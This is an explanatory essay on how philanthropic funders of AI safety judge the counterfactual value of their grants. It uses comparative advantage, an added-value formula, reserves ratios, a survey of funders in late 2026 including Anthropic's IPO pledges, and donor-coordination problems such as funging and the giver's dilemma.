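# Comparative advantage in funding AI safety organisations: how funders judge what a grant makes possible that others would not

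## What comparative advantage means for a funder, and who funds AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies and governments pay for some of it. Much of the rest (independent research groups, training programmes, policy institutes, people working alone on a stipend) depends on philanthropic grants, and a few funders supply most of that money. A funder can ask how good an applicant is, and also what its own grant would make possible that nobody else's would. The answers can differ a lot, since an excellent organisation may already have all the money it can use. Comparative advantage, an idea from the economics of trade, helps most with the second question.

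### Ricardo's argument, applied to grants

The English economist David Ricardo set out the argument in 1817 with two countries and two goods. In his example, England needs 100 men working for a year to make one unit of cloth and 120 to make one unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal is better at both, which economists call an absolute advantage. But Portugal gives up only about 0.89 units of cloth (80/90) for each unit of wine it makes, while England gives up 1.2 (120/100). So Portugal does best to make wine and buy English cloth, even though it could make the cloth with fewer men. If each country made one unit of each good, England would use 220 men and Portugal 170, and together they would have two units of each. If the same men in England made only cloth and those in Portugal made only wine, they would produce 2.2 units of cloth and just over 2.1 of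 wine.

A party has a comparative advantage in a task when it would give up less other valuable work to do the task than another party would. This can be true even if the other party would do the task better.

Funders are often limited by how much time their grant assessors have. Suppose that in one month a large funder can assess either 10 big grants to established organisations or 4 small grants to unknown ones, while a small fund can assess 3 of either kind.

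| | Big grants assessed in a month | Small grants assessed in a month | Big grants given up for each small one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large funder | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Small fund | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The large funder is better at both. Suppose three small applications come in. If the large funder assesses them, they take up three quarters of its month and leave time for 2.5 big grants. The small fund assesses 3 big ones, which makes 5.5 in all. If the small fund assesses the three small applications instead, the large funder can assess 10 big ones. The second arrangement covers the same small grants and 4.5 more big ones.

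The example covers only the number of assessments, not how much good they do. Suppose assessing a small grant leads to *v* times as much good as assessing a big one. In a month the large funder can assess 4 small grants or 10 big ones, so it should switch to small ones only if *v* is above 2.5. The small fund can assess 3 of either, so it should prefer small ones if *v* is above 1. Between 1 and 2.5, the large funder should therefore assess big grants and the small fund small ones. Below 1 both should assess big grants, and above 2.5 both should assess small ones. A small fund that thinks unknown applicants are by far the best opportunity in the field should therefore want the large funder to assess them too.

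Trade also has prices, which lead people to specialise without anyone planning it. Grantmakers have no equivalent, so a small fund has to ask the large one what it intends to do, or guess.

Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in AI safety, has already faced a choice like the large funder's. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026), one of its AI grantmaking staff, writes that it closed an open request for proposals so that staff could spend more time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, adding that they would rather have had the people to do both. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is at least $15,000 an hour, so in the ten hours it might take to assess a $50,000 grant to an unknown researcher, the same person could, on average, have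 placed $150,000. The average is a crude guide, because some renewals go through quickly and finding a founder takes far longer, but it helps explain why a funder of this size might pass over a small grant that it thinks well of.

People often say "comparative advantage" when they only mean what they are good at, which is absolute advantage. In AI safety the phrase also covers two separate things. A funder's advantage is being able or willing to fund what others cannot or will not. The funder may know an applicant personally, be able to decide within a week, or be free to support work that another funder avoids. For example, Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants, avoids some kinds of work. A grantee's advantage is whom or what it can reach. A group of former civil servants may get a meeting in a ministry that a better-known research institute would wait a year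 for.

A grantee can have a comparative advantage in doing the work without the funder having one in making the grant, and vice versa. If every large funder already backs a team of former civil servants, a small donor adds little by joining in, however good the team's contacts are. And a small donor may be the only likely funder of a project that any competent team could carry out, because the donor met this team first.

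### The funders in late 2026

Some of the figures below cover a year and others cover a fund's whole life, and two funders' figures include causes unrelated to AI.

| Funder | Latest figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion in 2026 | Expected AI grants from Good Ventures only |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion over the year from March 2026 | Pledge for all causes |
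| Longview Philanthropy | $266 million by June 2026 | AI risk, total since 2018 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Up to $100 million in 2026 | Planned giving to all causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $20–40 million in 2026 | Planned giving, mostly on AI risk |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30 million since 2023 | Money raised, some of it perhaps unspent |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million | Its first grant round |
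| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | About $6 million a year | Past average |

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The $1 billion is what lukeprog expected in May 2026, and dozens of other funders whom Coefficient advises add to it. This figure is separate from Coefficient's totals for all causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) put the all-cause total at over $1 billion for 2025, and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the organisation was on track for $2 billion for the year. AI therefore takes about half of the money. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy,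 Tuna said that more than $200 million of the 2025 total came from donors other than her and Moskovitz.

In November 2025 Coefficient made a single $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. That is about what SFF gives in a year, and six times what LTFF has usually given.

SFF distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Several part-time recommenders score the applicants. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has been a recommender, wrote in a comment on lukeprog's post that people who have been in the community for a while look into the applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, uses the same scoring process and plans four rounds a year. LTFF makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, many of them to individuals. In April 2026 it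 announced that it was looking for new leadership, and applicants may have to wait longer than usual. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund to fill urgent gaps.

Longview mostly advises rich donors on where to give. The running total on its website was $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. If Longview counted the same way both times, it moved about twice as much in those six months as in all its earlier years. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million. It finds most of its grants itself and doesn't answer most proposals.

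The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest funder to classify. This non-profit, which controls the company OpenAI, gave away just $7.6 million in 2024. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion, with no time frame, to health, AI's effects and similar causes, and in March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion within a year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. Its work closest to AI safety is called AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models.

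Governments also fund some AI safety work. In Britain, both the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency employ people who make AI safety grants. Governments in several countries have set up AI safety institutes. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that these institutes had struggled to keep staff, and that he saw "a huge space for philanthropy" until governments are ready to regulate. Berger runs the largest philanthropy in the field, so his opinion is not neutral, though Redwood's $36 million lends it some support.

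The figures in the table overlap, so they can't simply be added up. Moskovitz and LTFF both put money into Lightcone Commons, for example, and Longview's total consists largely of other people's grants. As a rough comparison, Coefficient's AI grants from Good Ventures would be nearly twice those of all the other funders in the table combined, even if Longview kept up its early 2026 pace and all of Macroscopic's money went to AI. This excludes the OpenAI Foundation, whose spending on AI safety is unclear. A small funder's comparative advantage therefore depends largely on what Coefficient cannot fund, does not want to fund or has no time to look at.

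### The money from Anthropic's listing

That balance may change because a large part of the stock in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is supposed to go to charity. The company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

The largest pool of potential funding is also the least firmly committed. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said that they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, KSL reported. In its registration filing, the company describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*). The founders have not yet decided the amounts, dates or recipients.

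Employees have made pledges of their own, which the company has agreed to match. It will give three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. The news site TechCrunch estimated the employees' part at $23 billion and the company's at $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Those sums assume a share price of about $95. At $83, they would total about $66 billion.

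In October, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The stake is worth about $70 billion at the listing price. It is unclear how much of it will reach outside safety groups. Anthropic mentioned large donations to non-profits, direct payments to particular populations and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and it listed safety research among the things it does inside the company. It ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

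Together these pools are worth roughly $250 billion at the listing price. Before the price was known, The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* put them at roughly 20% of the company's shares, which would be nearer $300 billion. Both totals change with the share price. By 23 November it had fallen from about $95 to under $88, which cut the value of the pools other than the founders' by $12 billion.

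Very little of this stock can reach a charity yet. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing, and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results. Mint reported that to sell more, they must commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, and many of them 60 days ahead. According to KSL, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Faisal also gives spring 2027 as the date for the first transfers of pledged shares and the company's match.

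The founders have to wait longer, because their lock-up agreement bars them from selling for up to 365 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explained that they may transfer up to 29% of their holdings earlier, once the company has reported its first-quarter 2027 results or 180 days have passed, whichever comes first. That will be mid-May 2027 at the latest.

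At the listing, each of the seven founders sold about $280 million of shares, nearly $2 billion in total, and none of them has to give that cash away. Faisal also lists the fixed sums the company has committed, none of which are for AI safety: $200 million to study AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area.

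The most quoted forecast is Berger's. In an interview with Smith published in September, Berger said that the new donors might give "$40-ish billion dollars a year". The figure rests on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new charitable assets. If donors spend 10% of that each year, they give $37 billion. The forecast therefore assumes that both companies list, that their value holds and that donors spend faster than most rich people have. The historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The $40 billion also covers every cause, from malaria to the arts, but a small share would transform AI safety. One twentieth would be $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient expected to grant for AI from Good Ventures in 2026.

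Organisations already involved in AI safety funding may guide much of the new money. Coefficient, Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project are well placed to advise Anthropic's donors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder). If they do guide it, the shortage of people to assess grants that already delays existing funding will affect the new money too.

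Timing also matters for smaller donors. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that if a lot of money will soon reach the charities a donor cares about, the donor's money does more good before it arrives. This is sound provided that the charity can use the money now and could not borrow against next year's income. On the current timetable, the argument holds until about spring 2027, because until then anyone with cash can fund work that most of Anthropic's staff cannot yet fund on any scale. After that, small funders will have to rely more on knowing about projects that larger funders have missed, or on being free to support projects that larger funders have to turn down.

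## Estimating what a grant adds

A donor who finds a good project still has to guess whether someone else would have paid for it. If so, the donor's money frees the other funder's money for another use, and the value of the grant depends on how good that other use is.

Let V be the value of the project, p the probability that another funder would pay for it anyway, and W the value of what that funder would otherwise do with the money. Without the donor's grant, the project goes ahead with probability p. With the grant it goes ahead for certain, and there is a probability p that the other funder now has money to spare, which does W of good elsewhere. The difference is

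added value = (1 − p)V + pW

Suppose V is 100, p is 0.7 and W is 60. The grant adds 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72. A second project, worth only 75, that nobody else would fund adds the full 75, so a donor who can afford just one of the two should choose the second project. If the other funder has better ideas and W is 80, the first grant adds 30 + 56 = 86 and is the better choice. The two grants add the same amount when W is about 64.

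Rearranging the formula gives V − p(V − W), the full value of the project less a deduction for displacement. The deduction is large only if another funder is likely to pay for the project and would spend the money on something much worse if it didn't have to. If the other funder's next project is just as good, it makes no difference which funder pays for which project. Being a project's only possible funder therefore matters less when the displaced money is well spent.

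The calculation works for grants of equal size. It leaves out what the donor's own money could do elsewhere, so the donor has to compare the 72 with the 75.

### Putting numbers on V, p and W

V needs no natural unit, because a donor choosing between grants can score each one against a familiar example. V should cover only what the project achieves beyond what the same people would have done otherwise. In *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, abrahamrowe (2025) calls this a fairly strong objection to looking at money alone, since talented people who join a mildly useful project may be leaving a better one.

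To estimate p, a donor can ask the applicant which funders have the proposal and when they will answer, then ask those funders whether they expect to support it. If four of the last ten similar applicants found money elsewhere, the donor can start with a p of 0.4 and adjust it for whatever is unusual about this applicant. Charities where abrahamrowe has worked often got 80% or more of their money from a single funder. For an organisation like that, p is mostly a guess about one funder's decision, which the donor may be able to resolve by emailing that funder.

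Sometimes the other funder says what it would fund. Scott Alexander, who has run a small grants programme, described such a case (filed under *Long Term Future Fund* in a fan archive of the blog Astral Codex Ten). He reasoned that if he received an AI safety proposal and a global poverty proposal of equal value, he should fund the poverty one and ask the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to fund the other. LTFF then offered to take every good AI proposal he received. With p that close to 1, an AI grant from Alexander would have added little more than W. But p can change, and by late 2023 LTFF was turning down promising applications because it had run short of money.

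W is the value of the grants that the other funder would make with a little more money, so the best guide to it is the applications that the funder only just turns down. *The grant decision boundary*, from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), describes in fictionalised form grants that staff narrowly accepted or rejected over six months, including a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception. Staff expected extra donations to pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. A donor whose grant replaces LTFF's money can use the list as a rough guide to W.

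*The fungibility question* (2024) includes a real example from GiveWell, a charity evaluator in global health, which was estimating the value of funding a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs. GiveWell estimated the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in if it did not pay at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. Based on how the Global Fund had reallocated unused money in the past, it also estimated that the money the other funder would save if GiveWell paid would do about 14% as much good elsewhere. A grant therefore keeps 83% of its value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. Overall, GiveWell estimated that a grant would be about 30 times as valuable as giving people cash in Sokoto, and 11 times in Togo. If the chance of another funder stepping in had been the only difference between the two places, the estimate for Togo would have been about 16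 times.

When W is as low as 14% of V, what the grant adds depends almost entirely on p. In AI safety, W is probably much closer to V, because the funders choose from overlapping pools of projects. At Togo's p of 0.65, if W were 80% of V, the grant would keep 87% of its value. In a related point about people who advise donors, abrahamrowe argues that moving $1 million from a use worth 95 units a dollar to one worth 105 does as much good as moving it from a useless project to one worth 10.

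There are two reasons to doubt that W is so high. One, which abrahamrowe raises, is that even the best opportunities may differ enormously in value. The other is that a funder with more money than good projects may leave the freed money unspent. This is a real possibility in late 2026, because Coefficient is limited more by staff than by money. A small donor may then help more by saving Coefficient's staff time, but only if the donor decides before a grantmaker there starts work on the application.

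### Part payments, early payments and unfilled jobs

Many grants cover only part of a project's cost. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) includes a two-year postdoc at Harvard, whose cost LTFF split with another fund because some of the research suited each of them better. To extend the formula, let s be the share that the donor pays, r the chance that the project finds all its money without the donor, and q the chance that it finds the rest once the donor has given. Then

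added value = (q − r)V + (r − q(1 − s))W

The first part is the value of the extra chance that the project happens. The second is the value of the change in what other funders can spend elsewhere. Suppose V is 100, W is 60, and a donor who pays 40% of the cost raises the project's chances from 0.2 to 0.8. The first part is 60. Other funders now expect to spend 48% of the project's cost on it instead of 20%, which leaves them less for other work, so the second part is −16.8 and the total is 43.2. That is 108 for each full project cost the donor spends, compared with 92 for a donor who pays for everything.

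GiveWell calls the money that a grant draws in from others "leverage". According to its *Revisiting leverage* (2018), GiveWell ignored leverage in its early years and counted all costs equally, whoever paid them, because this was simple and hard to manipulate. The opposite mistake is to treat other people's money as free. A donor who did this in the example would claim 60.

Another funder may be willing to pay, but only later. If the project would be worth only D by then, the grant adds V − pD + pW. With V at 100, p at 0.7 and W at 60 as before, if the delay reduces the project's value by a fifth, D is 80 and the grant adds 86 instead of 72. Such grants should be common until spring 2027, when much of the Anthropic money becomes available. If a delay would ruin the project, no sensible funder would pay late, so p is zero.

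Money adds least where an organisation cannot find people to hire. Suppose a research group receives $1 million but can fill only enough jobs to spend $300,000 of it this year. The other $700,000 goes into the bank, and next year the group asks its donors for $700,000 less. So p is close to 1 for that $700,000, and the donor has in effect given next year's donors money to spend elsewhere.

### Room for more funding, and the reserves ratio

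Room for more funding is the amount of extra money that an organisation could use well in a given period. To estimate it, a funder adds the cost of the planned work worth supporting to a sensible reserve, then subtracts the cash in hand and the income the organisation can expect without the grant. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2022) put the figure for that charity at $33.2 million, enough for about 6.4 million bed nets at $5.19 each to buy and deliver. GiveWell left its own future grants and recommendations out of the expected income. Including them would have made the gap look smaller, and GiveWell might then have decided not to fill it.

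A research group can't measure its plans in a unit like bed nets, so AI safety donors have used rougher tests. Larks, a donor with a background in institutional investment, published a comparison of the field's organisations every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks compared each organisation's research output with its budget, which gives a sense of average value but not of what an extra dollar would achieve. To measure urgency, Larks also divided each organisation's reserves, meaning cash and promised grants, by its budget for the next year. In 2018 Larks first subtracted any income that funders had already committed from the budget, but by 2021 used the plain ratio.

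These are three of the 2021 cases, with a last column that compares reserves with what the organisation had just spent.

| Organisation | Reserves | Spent in 2021 | Budget for 2022 | Reserves ÷ 2022 budget | Reserves ÷ 2021 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours (career advice) | $6.6m | $3.0m | $3.6m | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (support for university groups) | $2.4m | $2.3m | $2.0m | 1.2 | 1.0 |
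| AI Safety Support (coaching for new researchers) | $0.44m | $0.17m | $0.65m | 0.7 | 2.6 |

AI Safety Support looks the neediest of the three when judged by its plans, but the most comfortable when judged by its past spending. An organisation that plans to grow fast will always have a low ratio, so a donor who relies on the ratio also has to judge whether the growth is realistic and worthwhile.

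Larks thought charities had a fair case for holding some reserves. If it is expensive to build an organisation and to lose one, it makes little sense to let one close because a donor changed their mind in a bad month. But idle cash could pay for work now, and future donors can pay for future work. Larks also worried that an organisation with years of money in the bank no longer has to convince anyone that it is useful. In 2018 Larks gave little weight to requests for reserves of more than a year, and in 2021 to requests for reserves of much more than 18 months.

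Larks pointed out an odd consequence of this disagreement. If donors want charities to hold smaller reserves than the charities would like, a cautious charity may cut its spending to make its money last. Donors then decide it needs even less funding, and in the extreme case its budget shrinks to nothing and the money goes to groups that spend promptly. Larks did not mind this much, because it gets research done sooner.

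The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, shows how hiring can matter more than the ratio. In 2018 it won $13.4 million over three years from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). Larks rated its research very highly but judged that it needed talent more than money, and so was a better place to work than to donate to. The institute also needed the money for a researcher's whole contract in advance, which raised the effective cost of each hire. Larks reported that by 2021 the university had apparently stopped it from fundraising at all.

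In 2018 Larks gave some money to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, partly because it seemed to have more room for funding. The center already had about two years' reserves, twice what Larks had called plenty, so the size of its reserves clearly wasn't decisive. In 2021 Larks found that many of the groups doing the best research were companies or had enough money for their plans, and gave to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

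### Checking the guesses

The least certain number in the calculation is usually the probability that the applicant would have found the money elsewhere. Once a funder makes a grant, nobody can see what would have happened without it. Applicants have a reason to keep quiet about other offers, because a funder who hears of one may decide not to give. Few funders publish their refusals, so outsiders can't easily find out how often declined applicants get money elsewhere.

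GiveWell has put more work into estimating p than most funders, but its estimates still have wide ranges. When a reader asked why it had chosen 20% for Sokoto and not 5% or 80%, a staff member replied that such figures are "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024) gives a middle estimate that displacement cuts the value of the malaria drugs in Burkina Faso by 43%, with 25th and 75th percentile estimates of 23% and 64%. A 23% cut leaves the programme 24 times as good as cash, and a 64% cut leaves it 11 times as good. GiveWell paid the center, a think tank, $197,000 to ask health officials and large funders why they leave such programmes for others to fund.

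A funder can also check what happened to projects it declined. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) traced five bed-net campaigns that the Against Malaria Foundation considered in 2012 and 2013 but did not fund. In Nigeria, another funder filled the gap within a couple of months. Senegal waited about six months, Sierra Leone six to nine months, Togo at least 18 months, and Cameroon about three years. Because of the delay, Sierra Leone's campaign took place during an Ebola outbreak.

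Other funders had paid or agreed to pay in all five cases, but the delays mattered a great deal. Counting only whether others paid would put p at 1 and imply that the foundation's money would have added only W. By GiveWell's assumptions, 92% of nets are in use in the first year, 80% in the second and half in the third. Each net therefore provides about 2.2 years of use on average, 1.3 of them in the first 18 months, while people in Togo were waiting. Five cases are too few for a reliable average, and GiveWell had not established that lack of money caused every delay.

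GiveWell has since found an error in the other direction. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that GiveWell had underestimated how many people would get nets without its campaigns. Correcting this lowered its estimate of the campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 20–25%. The reviews described in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) are more systematic, but they cover only grants it made.

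Studies of science funding are larger, and they disagree. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over five years, an increase of about 7%. The working-paper version suggested that unsuccessful applicants find the money elsewhere, which would mean a high p.

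The science journalist Shawna Williams reported the opposite pattern among younger researchers in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*. Those who narrowly missed an important early-career award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who narrowly got it, partly because they applied for less. Many AI safety applicants are early in their careers and have no university salary to fall back on, so this result is probably the better guide to them.

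No AI safety funder appears to have published a check of this kind. LTFF's fictionalised near-misses come closest, but they do not cover what the applicants did next. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises foundations, surveys declined applicants. But Manzione, who directs its assessment tools, notes that this works only for funders with open applications, since those who seek out their own grantees have no declined applicants to survey. That would exclude most of Macroscopic's grantmaking, and more of Coefficient's now that it has closed its open request for proposals.

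The work would take LTFF or SFF little effort. A year after each round, staff could look for declined applicants in other funders' published grants and write to the rest to ask whether they had found money, worked unpaid or given up. Answers from applicants who narrowly missed funding would be the most useful, because what happens to weak proposals is poor evidence of what would happen to strong ones. Even a hundred replies would give small donors a better starting point for p than they have now.

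## How one funder's grant changes what others give

The added-value formula treats the chance that another funder would pay as fixed, but in practice funders respond to one another's grants. When one makes a grant, another may give less to the same project. GiveWell and many people in AI safety call this "funging", from "fungible". A grant can also attract money that the project would not otherwise have received. Which of these happens depends partly on the rules that large funders follow, and on whether grantees and other donors know them.

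### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other is going to pay, that donor does best to give the charity nothing and support something else. Both therefore have a reason to wait for the other and no reason to be honest about their plans.

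Suppose the gap is $100,000 and Alice and Bob both think filling it is worth 100. Each also has a second project in mind that could use another $100,000. Alice thinks her project is worth 60 and Bob's 20, while Bob thinks his is worth 60 and Alice's 20.

| What happens | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice fills the gap, Bob funds his second project | 120 | 160 |
| Bob fills the gap, Alice funds her second project | 160 | 120 |
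| Each pays half and spends the rest on their own second project | 140 | 140 |
| Both wait too long and fund only their second projects | 80 | 80 |

Alice would rather fill the gap herself than see it stay open (120 against 80), but she likes it best when Bob pays. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. It arises only because the two disagree about the second projects. If both thought each second project worth 60, every outcome in which the charity got its money would be worth 160 to each of them, and it would not matter who paid. Michelle Hutchinson made a similar point in a comment on the post, suggesting that donors with similar values should pool what they know and look for the next best project together.

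GiveWell's ideal was for Alice and Bob to be honest and pay half each. That year, a real donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million well, while the donor would have supported a total of up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell fully accounted for the planned gift, it would direct $1 million less to SCI, which would end up with $6.3 million whether or not the donor gave. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set its target at the midpoint, $6.8 million, so half of the donor's gift displaced other money.

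Another commenter, David Barry, tried averaging the totals that each side wanted, weighted by how much money each was putting in. But he saw that a donor who named $25 million as the right total could raise SCI's income by $4.35 million with a gift of $1 million. Funders have a reason to exaggerate the total they want if doing so can change how much another funder gives.

### Rules for a large funder

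A foundation can negotiate with another foundation, but not with thousands of individual donors. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) therefore compares rules that a large funder could announce or leave donors to infer. The table adds two more rules, which are to pay for everything at the start and to cover only half of any shortfall.

| What the large funder does | What another donor's $1 adds to the project | What it means for the grantee |
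|---|---|---|
| Pays the whole cost at the start | Nothing, unless the project can use more | Can plan at once, but depends on one funder |
| Waits, then pays whatever is missing | Nothing | Cannot plan until late, and gains by hiding other offers |
| Pays a fixed share, whatever others do | $1 | Can be open about other gifts, but gains by inflating its budget |
| Matches other gifts | $2 | Gains by reporting every gift, but its income depends more on other donors |
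| Waits, then pays half of what is missing | $0.50 | Loses 50 cents for each dollar of other money it reports |

In 2015 GiveWell chose the fixed share, which it called "splitting". It first added up the funding gaps it thought someone had to fill, which came to $24.9 million. It then took half the total of a longer list of good but less urgent gaps, and recommended that Good Ventures give the larger of the two sums, about $44.4 million. GiveWell chose half mainly because it did not want to base the figure on a forecast of individual giving. With a forecast, Good Ventures would have given less if individual donors were expected to give more. GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped the approach in 2016, and Good Ventures' gifts to these charities no longer depended on the size of their gaps.

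The blogger Ben Hoffman objected to this reasoning in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. He asked why a foundation should bargain with small donors who had not tried to exploit it, and argued that a funder so much richer than the rest should pay much more than half. He is right about the figure if a fair share means a share in proportion to wealth. His objection about bargaining is weaker, because donors who learn that their gifts make no difference may withdraw without any wish to exploit anyone.

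A fixed share also protects small donors less than the table suggests if an unfilled gap carries over to the next year. Suppose the large funder pays half of any gap each year. A small donor who gives $1 now makes next year's gap $1 smaller, so the large funder saves 50 cents then, 25 cents the year after, and eventually the whole dollar in total. Bed nets come close to this, because people who don't get a net this year still need one next year. Less of the gap carries over in AI safety, because a researcher who doesn't get a grant and takes a job in industry may not be available next year.

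In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), the economist discussed two ways to combine these rules. In both, the large funder pays half of a charity's target at the start. It could then wait for individuals to give and fill half of the remaining gap, or it could promise that every charity would reach at least 80% of its target. With a target of $100,000, individuals' first $30,000 would add nothing under the promise, since the large funder would have paid it anyway, and every dollar after that would count in full. Ali thought that donors might take a couple of years to notice that their gifts made no difference. The few funders of AI safety talk to each other and would probably notice within one grant round, though his estimate may hold for people who give to malaria charities in December.

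### A disputed $200,000

In early 2023, an AI safety project received $200,000 from SFF while it was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). Open Philanthropy later agreed to fund the smaller of the budgets they had discussed, minus the $200,000. In effect, SFF's grant freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy to spend elsewhere.

SFF's money came before any promise from Open Philanthropy, but the person who raised the story in an online forum mistakenly thought that Open Philanthropy had cut a grant it had already promised. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff did not recognise the case, but agreed that it is not good to deduct other funders' money in full after committing to fund something.

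A researcher whose own grant had once been reduced in this way defended the practice. A funder may think that a project is good with $100,000 but worse with $200,000, because it would try to grow too fast, as several AI safety projects have. If this funder gives $100,000 and SFF then adds another $100,000, the funder would think its own grant had done harm. But the researcher also acknowledged that the practice might lead grantees to hide other offers, and other funders to avoid any project that Open Philanthropy could be expected to support.

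An SFF recommender proposed that funders only partly adjust for each other's grants. If two funders of similar size want a project to have different amounts, each pays half of the amount it wants. If one wants the project to have $100,000 and the other wants it to have $200,000, they pay $50,000 and $100,000, and the project gets $150,000. This is much harder to exploit than Barry's average, because if the second funder pretends to want $300,000, it has to pay the extra $50,000 itself. The rule requires each funder to know that the other is interested, since a project with only one willing funder would get half of what that funder thinks it should have.

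Small donors can protect themselves by stating what their money is for. Open Philanthropy asked holders of one of its research scholarships to report any other award above $1,000 for tuition or living costs. By default it did not allow two awards for the same expenses, but it might make an exception if the other funder explicitly meant its award to add to Open Philanthropy's. In the 2023 case, the grantee wished it had made clear that SFF's money could be used outside the programme Open Philanthropy was funding.

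### When grantees or funders cap one funder's share

Open Philanthropy used to limit its share of some budgets. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, aiming to support about half of MIRI's annual budget (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half. It quotes Open Philanthropy's reason, that an organisation too dependent on one funder is "fragile".

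This was a preference, not a firm rule. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of some organisations' money, and when it calculated its fair share based on its portion of all available funding, the result was often closer to two thirds. Its staff also told individual donors that Open Philanthropy often filled a whole funding gap with a single grant. Other large funders have similar preferences. Animal Charity Evaluators expected most of them to avoid being a charity's sole or majority supporter. If every funder insists on giving less than half, a charity needs at least three funders.

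In 2018 Larks, who reviewed the field's organisations each year, criticised Open Philanthropy's limit as donation matching under another name. Larks thought most matching for a single charity was somewhat dishonest, despite having once provided the money for such a scheme. Larks argued that at best the charity had to spend money finding other donors, who then had to do their own research, and at worst a good project went without funding. The criticism is strongest for research that few outsiders can judge, such as MIRI's mathematics, and weaker where the grantee itself wants several funders.

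Some grantees limit how much of their funding comes from one funder. In 2013 GiveWell capped its requests to Good Ventures at 20% of its operating budget, and later raised the cap to 50% for the part of its work that became Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of Coefficient's top AI grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. Coefficient points out that this can create an implicit match, in which each $1 from another funder lets the grantee accept about $1 more from Good Ventures. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

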